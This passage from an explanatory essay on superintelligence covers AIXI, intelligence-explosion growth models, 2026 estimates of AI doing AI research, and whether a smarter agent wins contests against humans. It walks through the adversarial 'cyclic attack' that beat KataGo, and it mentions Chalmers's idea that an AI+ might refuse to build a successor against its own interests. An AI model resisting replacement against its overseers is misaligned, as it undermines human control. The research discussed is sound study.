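An environment with a ten-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a twenty-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it can only play chess, which takes a fairly long program to describe and so has little weight. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards in the past would score higher, because it would earn some reward in a great many simple environments.

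The weights express Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. People asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that also fits the four numbers and continues with 58. The no-free-lunch theorem does not make all agents equal on this measure, because the weights make environments with a simple pattern count for more than patternless ones.

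*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind the weights. When two hypotheses fit the same data equally well, the data give no reason to prefer either, so a preference for the simpler one is an assumption about the world. An agent that makes a different assumption may rank differently.

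### How AIXI learns and plans

Before he and Legg published the measure, Hutter had described the agent that gets the highest score on it, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). The agent, AIXI, works as follows:

1. Before it has seen anything, AIXI treats every computable environment as a possible description of its situation and gives each one the weight 2^(−K(μ)).
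2. After each observation and reward, it raises the weights of the environments that predicted them well and lowers the others, following Bayes' rule.
3. It considers every course of action open to it and every response that might follow, and works out the expected reward of each plan, averaged over all the environments with their current weights.
4. It takes the first action of the best plan and returns to step 2.

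AIXI needs no separate rule for when to experiment. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI gives up some reward to experiment when the knowledge is likely to bring more reward later. It stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about its environment.

AIXI gets the highest universal intelligence score almost by construction, because the measure is a weighted average of rewards and AIXI chooses the actions that maximise that same weighted average. Legg and Hutter derived the measure from earlier work on AIXI. Genewein and colleagues note that a specialised program that beats AIXI on one benchmark would fall behind as the range of tasks grew, provided both had the same training data.

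### Two doors

An agent can have the best average reward across possible worlds without doing best in each one. Suppose an agent faces two doors and can go through only one, which locks behind it. In the first world, the left door leads to a reward of 1 and the right door to nothing. In the second world, the rewards are swapped. The two worlds look identical until the agent has chosen. Suppose also that the first world is slightly simpler to describe, so it has a weight of 0.6 and the second has 0.4.

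| Agent | Reward in the first world | Reward in the second world | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes left | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Always goes right | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With these weights AIXI goes left, which gives the best average reward. In the second world it gets nothing, while an agent that turns right without thinking gets the full reward. No agent can expect the full reward in both worlds, because one that goes left with probability *p* expects *p* in the first and 1 − *p* in the second, which add up to 1. More intelligence would not help, because the agent has no evidence about which world it is in before the door locks. If it could come back and try the other door, it would learn which world it was in from a single mistake.

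Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a less intelligent player can do better. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". The player gets the note only by answering "yes". By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player is answering "yes" every time, but anyone who says "yes" to that note gets shot. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence means taking the actions most likely to succeed given what one knows, even if they sometimes fail.

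*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) turns this kind of example into a general proof. For any two agents that would at some point act differently, there is a computable environment that runs normally up to that point, then gives the first agent full reward forever and the second none. Another environment does the reverse. So no agent, including AIXI, can do at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some.

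This limits Felten's reply to Kelly. No machine could outperform people in every computable environment, because some environments reward exactly what a person would do. At most, a machine could outperform people on every dimension that matters, and somebody has to decide which ones do. That is not very difficult for practical purposes, since most people would include medicine and engineering and leave out a game that punishes players for sensible answers.

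### Incomputability and the choice of prior

No computer can run AIXI, because no program can find the shortest description of everything it is given. A program can sometimes approach an incomputable answer by revising its guess until it settles on the right one, even if nobody can tell when that has happened. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that even this method fails for AIXI. They also described a version of AIXI for which the method works, and whose expected reward is within a small amount, chosen in advance, of the maximum. Genewein and colleagues' statement that ever more powerful systems could approximate AIXI "from below" is best understood as a claim about AIXI's performance, since its exact choices cannot be approximated this way.

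Hutter's original paper includes a version that a computer could run in principle. It does at least as well as any other agent whose program is at most *l* bits long and computes for at most *t* steps per action. It runs every program up to that length, which takes about *t* × 2^*l* steps per action. For programs of only 1,000 bits, or about 125 typed characters, 2^*l* is roughly 10³⁰¹, so practical systems have to find good programs without trying them all.

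The other difficulty is that AIXI's prior, the set of weights it starts with, depends on the choice of reference computer, because a program that is short on one computer may be long on another. Legg and Hutter considered this minor, since a fixed-length program can translate any program for one computer into a program for the other. For prediction alone, the choice has only a limited effect on the number of errors. But AIXI has to act as well as predict, and Leike and Hutter showed that the choice can then determine whether it performs well or badly.

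"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" describes a "dogmatic prior", which can make AIXI stick to any computable way of behaving, such as doing nothing. The prior gives a very large weight to an environment that is ordinary while the agent does nothing, but cuts off all reward for ever as soon as it does anything else. An AIXI with this prior will do nothing as long as doing nothing promises some reward. It never finds out that the penalty isn't real, because it would have to act to test it. In a prediction task, a dogmatic AIXI could keep to a rule that gets one bit in three right, which is worse than guessing.

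Leike and Hutter concluded that universal intelligence is subjective. An AIXI with one prior can score close to the minimum under another, and there is a prior under which an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. This is a considerable retreat from Hutter's position in 2000, when he offered strong arguments that AIXI was "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". He and Leike call the bad priors unnatural, but an earlier attempt to define a natural reference computer had failed.

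Extra exploration reduces the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if it were true. But exploration is dangerous when some actions can't be undone. Leike and Hutter discuss one agent that explores enough to approach optimal performance over time, whatever its prior, but it must take actions that it knows will probably greatly reduce its reward.

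The best possible ability is therefore not fully defined until someone specifies what a reasoner should expect before it has any evidence. This choice matters less when evidence is plentiful. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training on as much data as possible from interesting sources may be the remedy, because the data would then supply much of the initial expectation that, in the theory, comes from the choice of reference computer.

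### Uneven abilities in 2026

The systems that companies run in 2026 are far from AIXI, and their abilities are very uneven, or "jagged", as researchers call it. Genewein and colleagues list recent achievements that include a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. They also find clear weaknesses in robust planning, in tasks with very long inputs, and in continual learning, which is learning that goes on after training.

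A jagged profile is good evidence that a system is not yet a superintelligence, since the usual definitions require superiority in practically every field. It is much weaker evidence that superintelligence is impossible. The profile is uneven relative to people, whose own abilities would look just as uneven measured against a calculator. On Felten's account, a machine that overtakes people on one dimension after another has a jagged profile for most of that process. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect that the first system to match the median person on most tasks will already be superhuman on many of them.

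Of these weaknesses, limited continual learning is the most relevant to generality. AIXI is general because it can learn about an unfamiliar environment while acting in it, not because it starts out with many skills. A model that knows a great deal but learns little after training lacks part of that ability. Genewein and colleagues call continual learning a very active area of research and leave open whether current methods have fundamental shortcomings.

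Jagged profiles would be evidence against one mind being best at everything if they came from the trade-offs that Kelly and Hoel describe, where improving a model's weak points would weaken some of its strengths. Such a trade-off is most plausible for a system of fixed size. Developers keep adding computing power and improving their algorithms, so a new general model can surpass an older specialist even if the trade-off exists. A specialist with the same resources as the new model might still do better at its own task.

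It also matters what counts as one mind. Kelly predicts that no single entity will outdo people at everything they do. Genewein and colleagues allow a superintelligence to consist of millions of running copies, and describe how a society of AIs could train specialist copies as needed. A loose collection of programs would not meet Bostrom's requirement of a single intellect, just as the scientific community does not. A general system that trains its own specialists and combines their results has a better claim to being a single intellect, but it would still do no better at each task than the best specialist it could train or borrow in the time available.

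## Whether self-improvement makes ability unlimited

A system that could improve its own design might keep improving long after it had surpassed humans, and we can easily assume that it would never stop. Chalmers (2010) set out the argument for this kind of growth premise by premise in *The Singularity*, along with the ways it could fail.

### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers distinguishes three levels. AI is a system at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument, which assumes at every step that no "defeater" gets in the way, runs:

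1. People will create AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. AI+ will in turn lead to AI++ soon after.
4. AI++ will therefore arrive within a few centuries or so.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems.

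Chalmers gives two reasons to expect human-level AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster.

Whether the first AI leads to AI+ depends on how people build it. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible. Brain emulation is not obviously extendible either, because a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the brain. Machine learning is probably extendible, because people can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

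The step to AI++ is Good's intelligence explosion. It relies on a premise missing from Good's paragraph, the proportionality thesis, which holds that design ability rises at least in step with intelligence. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations multiply intelligence by more than 100. Chalmers points out that the thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach AI++, not forever.

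He sorts the possible failures into three groups:

- **Structural obstacles.** Human intelligence might already be near the maximum, people might be unable to build anything smarter than themselves, or the gains might shrink from one generation to the next.
- **Correlation obstacles.** A capacity that improves itself, such as programming, might not bring with it the capacities people care about, such as solving scientific or social problems.
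- **Defeaters.** Some are situational, such as a war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational: people might decide not to build AI+ or might prevent others from building it, and an AI+ might judge that a successor was against its own interests.

Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, and motivational defeaters the likeliest reason for an explosion not to happen.

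### Three growth curves

A simple equation shows how much depends on the returns:

dI/dt = c · I^p

*I* is ability, *t* is time and *c* sets the pace. The exponent *p* determines how strongly current ability affects the rate of improvement. If ability quadruples, the rate doubles when *p* is 0.5, quadruples when *p* is 1, and rises sixteenfold when *p* is 2. The table uses *c* = 1 and a starting ability of 1.

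| Time | p = 0.5, I = (1 + t/2)² | p = 1, I = e^t | p = 2, I = 1/(1 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | Infinite |
| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | No value |

For *p* = 2, dividing both sides by *I*² and integrating gives 1 − 1/*I* = *t*, or *I* = 1/(1 − *t*), so ability passes every finite level as *t* approaches 1. The same happens for any *p* above 1 as *t* approaches 1/(*p* − 1), which is 10 when *p* = 1.1. If *p* is 1 or less, ability still grows without limit but is finite at any given time.

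### Why the infinity is not a forecast

The infinite value comes from assuming that the same rule holds however large *I* becomes. The equation has no term for running out of energy, chips, data or good ideas. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats the infinity as a sign of where the model must break down, and doubts that anyone in the field expects ability to actually become infinite.

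*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) cites a precedent from population growth. A 1960 model fitted past growth with a curve of this kind and predicted an infinite world population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and projections show the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Adding a ceiling to the equation for *p* = 2 produces the same kind of bend. Suppose that ability cannot exceed 1,000:

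dI/dt = I² · (1 − I/1000)

While *I* is small, the term in brackets is close to 1 and the curve is almost the same as before. As *I* nears 1,000, the term shrinks towards zero and growth stops. At *t* = 1, where the original equation gives infinity, ability is about 185. By *t* = 1.01 it is about 984, and it never passes 1,000. The result is an S-curve that rises slowly at first, then very steeply, then flattens. The steep part is still an explosion by any ordinary standard, so a ceiling does not mean that the growth would be modest.

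Improvement also happens in rounds, which is another reason to doubt that ability would become infinite. Chalmers describes a machine that takes two years to build a successor twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The successor needs one year for the next round, the one after that six months, and so on, so infinitely many generations fit into four years. But the fiftieth generation, about 107 times as intelligent as the first machine, would have to design and build its successor within about a tenth of a microsecond, and no chip factory works that fast.

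*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that rounds of self-improvement make ability infinite by a finite date only if the gains add up without limit and the durations of all the rounds add up to a finite total. If every round takes at least some minimum time, ability stays finite at every date, however large the gains. Growth can still be faster than exponential. For example, an ability that starts at 1 and increases by its own square each round goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442, which would take two and a half years at six months a round.

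### Whether returns hold up

The equations do not determine which exponent is realistic. Yudkowsky framed this as a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much ability a mind gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. He noted in 2013 that there was no formal model of smarter agencies producing even smarter ones.

Chalmers's evidence for good returns was brief. He argued that Alan Turing's design ability was relatively close to an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single data point from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and cannot show that returns stay high over many rounds of self-improvement. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing machines. Both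 replies are convincing. The example shows that returns can be high at one moment, which few sceptics deny.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but no runaway growth. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he gives diminishing returns as one reason to doubt such growth. If each generation improves by only half as much as the one before, a system can improve itself infinitely many times without ever doubling its original ability. In Chalmers's own example, ability that grows by 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and so on levels off about 21% above the starting point.

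Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, answers that some shrinking gains still add up to infinity. For example, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on has no upper limit. This is correct, so diminishing returns alone do not settle whether ability is limited, because shrinking gains can add up to a finite or an infinite total. However, this sum grows so slowly that it takes 12,367 terms to pass 10. Gains of this kind would produce an explosion only if the rounds of self-improvement also became extremely short.

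Walsh's other main objection is that a system can be good at a task without being good at improving itself. He wrote that although neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, it was people who had improved the method that trained them. Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at AI research too, but he concedes that this is probably Walsh's strongest objection, because nobody knows how much improvement is possible. A speech recogniser cannot write training code, but current AI systems can, so the objection now concerns how good they are at it. Walsh also thought that intelligence might have inherent limits, and saw no reason to assume they were either close to human intelligence or far beyond it.

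Thorstad argues more broadly that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs. In the 2000s it yielded less than one. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip between 1971 and 2014, but their research became eighteen times less productive, so they needed more people and money to keep up. Thorstad argues that replacing the researchers with AIs would not help, because the problems themselves have become harder.

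This evidence weakens a well-known model from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI's rate of improvement equals the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. To get growth towards infinity, Bostrom assumed that effort is proportional to the AI's intelligence and that difficulty is inversely proportional to it. These assumptions give the equation with *p* = 2. He supported the assumption about difficulty with the record of computer hardware, supposing that roughly constant effort had produced regular doublings. Thorstad points out that the effort had in fact grown enormously.

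Harder ideas do not rule out an explosion, though, because an AI that improves also adds to the research effort. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows this with a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

1. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, *L* the amount of research labour and *δ* a constant. The model is dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β).
2. The exponent *λ*, at most 1, allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas become harder to find.
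3. If AIs do all the research, labour is the available computing power *C* multiplied by the efficiency with which the software uses it, so L = C · A.
4. Substituting this gives dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β).

With computing power held fixed, this is the earlier growth equation with *p* = 1 + *λ* − *β*, so *p* exceeds 1 whenever *λ* is greater than *β*. If *λ* is 0.8 and *β* is 0.5, *p* is 1.3 and the quantity of AI labour explodes, even though ideas keep getting harder to find. If the two values are swapped, *p* is 0.7 and there is no explosion. Thorstad's examples show that *β* is above zero, but not whether it is less than *λ*. Even when the quantity of AI labour explodes in this model, individual AI researchers need not become any cleverer.

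Chollet's 2017 essay, which used the no-free-lunch theorem against general intelligence, also argued that self-improvement would be limited because intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as much as on a brain. A gifted child who grew up in the wild would not become a scientist, and most human ability is stored outside people's heads, in books, tools and institutions. Improving the brain without changing its environment would therefore add little ability. Chollet also saw science as a system that already improves itself, since its discoveries help produce further ones, but he judged that it progresses at a roughly steady rate while consuming exponentially growing resources.

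The argument works well against a single mind that rewrites its own code in isolation. It is weaker against systems that start with much of the written record of human culture, run in many copies, and use laboratories and factories. Their environment could improve along with them, although the time needed for experiments and construction would limit how fast some of that improvement happens.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of scale. Thorstad cites a survey in which exponentially more computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go Elo ratings, which measure playing strength. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that Elo is logarithmic. The same players improved exponentially if strength is measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Walsh and Chalmers accept that a change of scale can turn an explosion into steady growth or the reverse.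 A more useful measurement is the effect of better AI on AI research.

### Measurements in 2026

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to estimate that effect. They use elasticities: the elasticity of one quantity with respect to another is the percentage by which it changes when the other rises by 1%. In their basic model, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find further improvements to the algorithms. Existing algorithms also make new ones easier or harder to find directly. Progress accelerates without any growth in human labour or computing power if

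direct effect + (effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability) > 1.

If the direct effect were 0.5, for instance, the two effects in brackets would have to multiply to more than 0.5, so a small value for one could offset a large value for the other.

To put numbers on the condition, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the gain per point since coding agents appeared is about 9%. This is below the threshold, but it has been rising, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a note published by METR (2026), the research organisation where two of these economists work, they call the calibration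 "very loose" and say that they cannot exclude an extended and rapid acceleration.

The share of AI research done by AI is a different measure from the pace of progress, and Anthropic has reported on both. Its *When AI builds itself* describes how the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and states that a system able to design its own successor without help has not arrived and is not inevitable. Anthropic later estimated that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, though its own models made the ratings. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which covers that model's testing, the company reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

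These findings are compatible, because the work that AI does not speed up can hold back the rest. Thorstad notes that if nine-tenths of a process became instantaneous and the last tenth took as long as before, the whole would be only ten times faster. Experiments on new AI systems need a lot of computing power, and more researchers cannot always make up for a shortage of it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether they can, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the paper's findings as inconclusive.

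Bottlenecks can also turn an acceleration into a temporary spurt. Suppose that training an AI has two necessary parts, each using half the computing, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if that part no longer needed any computing, the total would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, which makes such spurts likely. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will make progress look more linear than exponential in retrospect, since adding more agents to a problem also adds repetition and waste.

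Fast progress is not itself a sign of an explosion. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, much like Yudkowsky's *k*. The number is above 1 when small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, if people and money are driving it. The number can also pass 1 before any acceleration is visible. So neither impressive new models nor a steady trend is enough to show whether the number is above 1.

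### Abilities with a ceiling

Even if the threshold is passed and the explosion is large, it might not extend to every ability. In an economic version of Chalmers's correlation obstacle, Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and show that the narrow ones could accelerate while the broad ones did not.

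Chalmers's own formal version comes closest to a claim of unlimited ability. He imagines a self-amplifying capacity *G*, such as programming, and another capacity *H* that people care about. If a large enough *G* can produce any level of *H*, and *G* keeps growing, *H* will also reach arbitrarily high levels. The reasoning is valid, but the first premise is false for any *H* that has a maximum, such as skill at tic-tac-toe. Chalmers expected physics to stop the growth, so he did not present the formal result as a forecast.

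*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) uses imagined worlds to illustrate how an environment can limit intelligence. In a world that contained only tic-tac-toe, nothing could be more intelligent than the best strategy, and faster computers would only make the same moves sooner. A chess world also has a best strategy, but finding it by searching every line of play to the end needs far too much computing power. Players could therefore keep improving for a very long time without reaching the limit.

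Hutter then shows how easily a choice of scale can create an infinity. Suppose perfect chess has an intelligence of 1 and the best program at time *t* has an intelligence of *t*. Its score rises steadily to 1. If we replace each score *I* with 1/(1 − *I*), the program's score goes to infinity at *t* = 1, although it plays the same moves. An infinite score means perfect chess, and even a perfect player can do no better than the position allows.

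Hutter also distinguishes faster thinking from better thinking. If a simulated mind and its simulated surroundings both ran a thousand times faster, the mind would notice no difference; only outside observers would. If the mind alone ran faster, it would have more time to think about each observation and should make better decisions, but each new piece of information would seem to take a thousand times longer to arrive. Hutter suspects that there is a limit to what any amount of thought can extract from limited information. Walsh doubts that speed would help much, and adapts Vinge's example to argue that a faster-thinking dog would still be unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy calls this speculation until someone can test it on an accurate simulation of a dog.

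For the real world, Hutter's upper limit is AIXI, the idealised agent with the highest universal intelligence. He doubts that humans are already close to it but cannot rule it out. If they are far below it, an intelligence explosion could make machines much more intelligent before they reached the limit. Even a tiny advantage near the limit might decide which of two competing machines prevailed. A larger explosion would bring a machine closer to the best possible performance at each task, but it would not change which problems that performance can solve.

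## Why the smarter player is expected to win

Even if self-improvement levelled off, it could leave a machine far ahead of people. Many writers expect such a machine to win any contest against humans. They usually infer this from chess, where a weak player cannot predict a much stronger player's moves but can confidently predict who will win.

### Predicting the result without the moves

In the essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky compares Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, with a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell their chess apart. If he had to guess either player's next move, he would pick the one that looked best to him. His belief that Kasparov is better therefore doesn't change his forecast of any single move, but it does change his forecast of the result, because he thinks the game is more likely to end in one of the huge number of positions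 in which Kasparov has won.

He compares this to being driven to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The passenger cannot predict any of the turns but can predict arriving at the airport, and needs to know only that the driver wants to get there, plans well enough and knows the city.

Yudkowsky and Soares extend the inference to AI in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book. Only someone at least as good at chess as the program Stockfish 17 can predict its moves, but anyone can predict that it will beat them. They argue that the smarter an AI is, the harder it is to predict its actions and the easier it is to predict that it will get what it is aiming for. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, concluded that there is little point in working out how a fight with such a machine would go. The blogger titotal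 quotes him in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* as saying that "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent".

Readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected that many mindless things are predictable in the same way. A pinball ends up in the bottom hole whatever path it takes. A commenter in a later LessWrong discussion of the essay added that a long series of coin tosses comes out close to half heads. A thermostat is a closer match because it varies its actions to keep the result the same. Nobody can predict when it will switch the heating on next week, but the room will stay at 20°C. The reader who suggested this comparison thought it removed the mystery. We expect Kasparov to win because he has a record of beating ordinary masters.

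In a hard enough frost, a thermostat can't keep a room warm, however well it switches, because the heater is too weak. Similarly, an agent that steers well towards a goal will reach it only if the goal is within its power. Nobody has observed a superintelligence in action, so a forecast that it would win depends on the kind of contest.

### What the inference needs

The inference works for chess between an amateur and a top program. It carries over to another contest if four premises hold there:

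1. Skill decides the contest.
2. There is headroom, so that one side can play much better than the other.
3. The two sides start from comparable positions.
4. The weaker side has no simple path to a draw or a win.

The premise that both sides start from comparable positions fails in chess when the stronger player starts with fewer pieces. The other premises fail in various well-known games, even when both sides start equal.

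### The Elo formula

Elo ratings turn a difference in playing strength into an expected result. If *d* is the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's, the weaker player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0.

titotal estimates his own rating at about 1100 and gives 3549 for Stockfish 14. The difference is 2,449, and 2,449/400 is about 6.12. Ten to that power is about 1.3 million, so his expected score is about one point in 1.3 million games.

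| Weaker player | Stronger player | Difference | Weaker player's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur, 1100 | Better amateur, 1500 | 400 | 1 in 11 |
| Amateur, 1100 | Chess master, 2200 | 1,100 | about 1 in 560 |
| Amateur, 1100 | Magnus Carlsen, 2853 | 1,753 | about 1 in 24,000 |
| Amateur, 1100 | Stockfish 14, 3549 | 2,449 | about 1 in 1.3 million |
| Carlsen at his peak, 2882 | A later Stockfish, 3700 | 818 | about 1 in 110 |

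Every 400 points of rating difference multiplies the odds against the weaker player by ten. The figure of 1.3 million is extrapolated from this rule, since nobody has played enough games to observe it. titotal calls the estimates crude for very large differences and thinks his real chance of winning is much lower, roughly the chance of stumbling on a bug in the program. An expected score also differs from a chance of winning, since one point in 1.3 million games could mean two draws and no wins.

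Ratings also show how much room for improvement there is in chess. In *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a parable from November 2025, a chess player denies that anyone could be far better than he is. He argues that the most important lessons come first, so a professional who has played three times as many games can know only a little more. His listener asks whether he would like to bet on that. Small differences in skill add up over a game, even though he may be right that each further lesson teaches less. A player who blunders on 2% of moves has about a 45% chance of getting through 40 moves without a blunder, compared with about 96% for a player who blunders on 0.1% of moves.

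### Games of chance

Skill does not help a player call a fair coin toss. A superintelligence would be right half the time, unless it could measure or influence the coin.

Backgammon and poker combine skill with luck, so skill shows only over many rounds. If the better player wins 55% of rounds, that player will be ahead about 84% of the time after 101 rounds and about 99.9% of the time after 1,001. The developers of the poker program Libratus had it play 120,000 hands against four professionals in 2017 because a few hundred hands would have shown very little.

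A commenter on the LessWrong version of *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* applies this to conflict in the real world, where everyone acts under great uncertainty. Greater intelligence might then help only on average over a very long time, and might not decide a single contest. This is a good reason not to be certain of the result, but a weaker reason to expect a close fight, because a single struggle can contain thousands of decisions. Skill can add up over those decisions, as it does over hands of poker, unless one piece of early luck decides the outcome.

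### Games that perfect play draws

Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved by computer in 2007 that checkers, like tic-tac-toe, ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. Tic-tac-toe leaves no room for greater skill, but checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and no person can remember what to do in all of them. A perfect program can never beat a perfect opponent, but it will still beat people who fail to find the drawing strategy or make mistakes in carrying it out.

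Some strategies need no skill at the game. Suppose an amateur plays two grandmasters at once, with white against one and black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. The grandmasters are in effect playing each other, so the amateur is certain to score one point out of two. The Elo formula would predict a score of almost zero, because it applies to players who come up with their own moves.

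### How amateurs beat a superhuman Go program

The best-known case of a weaker side having a simple path to a win comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a free Go program, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. During training, this adversary could query KataGo's neural network to predict its replies.

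The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still won 72% when KataGo used ten million steps of search for each move. The adversary does not play Go well, and human amateurs can beat it easily. Its main method, the cyclic attack, works as follows:

1. The adversary builds a small group of stones that cannot be captured.
2. It lures KataGo into surrounding that group, so that KataGo's stones form a ring.
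3. It surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, then loses all the stones in it.

People can learn the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play.

In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. In the first, KataGo's developers had trained it on hand-made examples of the attack. In the second, the researchers trained it through repeated rounds against new adversaries. In the third, they built a Go program with a different kind of neural network. Each defence helped against known attacks, but newly trained adversaries won 91% of their games against the first, 81% against the second and 78% against the third. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring.

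Go is a game of skill in which players have a lot of room to improve, and both sides started on equal terms, yet KataGo lost to an adversary that was a much weaker player. Elo ratings cannot describe this situation. KataGo beats ordinary amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, so no three ratings can put every winner above the player it beats.

The experiment also shows that the weaker side needed a lot of help. The researchers could play a copy of KataGo as often as they liked, and the copy did not learn from its losses. People facing a machine for the first time, with no copy to practise on, might never find its weak point. The machine might still have one, and great strength against ordinary opponents is not good evidence against that.

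### Positions that Stockfish misjudges

Chess programs also have blind spots. In a fortress, the side with fewer pieces draws the game by arranging them so that the other side cannot break in. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives a constructed example, in which White's extra pieces can achieve nothing and Black can move the king back and forth forever. People see the draw at once, but Stockfish rates the position as winning for White. It relies on searching many moves ahead, and finds the draw only when its search reaches the point where the fifty-move rule would end the game. That rule lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

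This happens in real games too. In April 2025 Stockfish played another program, Leela Chess Zero, and rated its position as almost certainly won. Leela gave up its queen to set up a fortress that, according to The Spectator's chess column, humans can easily see. Stockfish found no way through, although it won the match. According to the post about Stockfish, Leela is no better at such positions, so its success may not be typical.

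According to a commenter on the post, the flaw persists because Stockfish's developers test every change in a long series of games between versions of the program, and detecting fortresses has not won enough games to justify the added complexity. The flaw has little effect on Stockfish's results because opponents can rarely force a fortress. KataGo's weakness is much more serious, since an opponent can steer towards it from an empty board.

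### Efficiency

Yudkowsky has a name for the property that KataGo lacks. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, a page on a wiki about AI alignment, calls an agent efficient relative to you, in a given domain, if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict in advance. The idea has two parts:

- **Epistemic efficiency** concerns estimates. A superintelligence would not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star. But you could not predict that its estimate would be 10% too high, because it could follow the same reasoning as you and correct the estimate.
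- **Instrumental efficiency** concerns strategies. The agent's strategy serves the agent's own goals at least as well as the best strategy you can think of.

The model for the first part is the stock market, where prices are often wrong but hardly anyone can reliably say in which direction. For the second part, Arbital's *Superintelligent* gives a rule. Let *U* measure how far the agent gets what it wants, and let π₀ and π₁ be two strategies. If you estimate that E[*U* | π₀] < E[*U* | π₁], meaning that the agent can expect more from π₁, you should not expect it to follow π₀. It might not follow π₁ either, since it may know of a better strategy.

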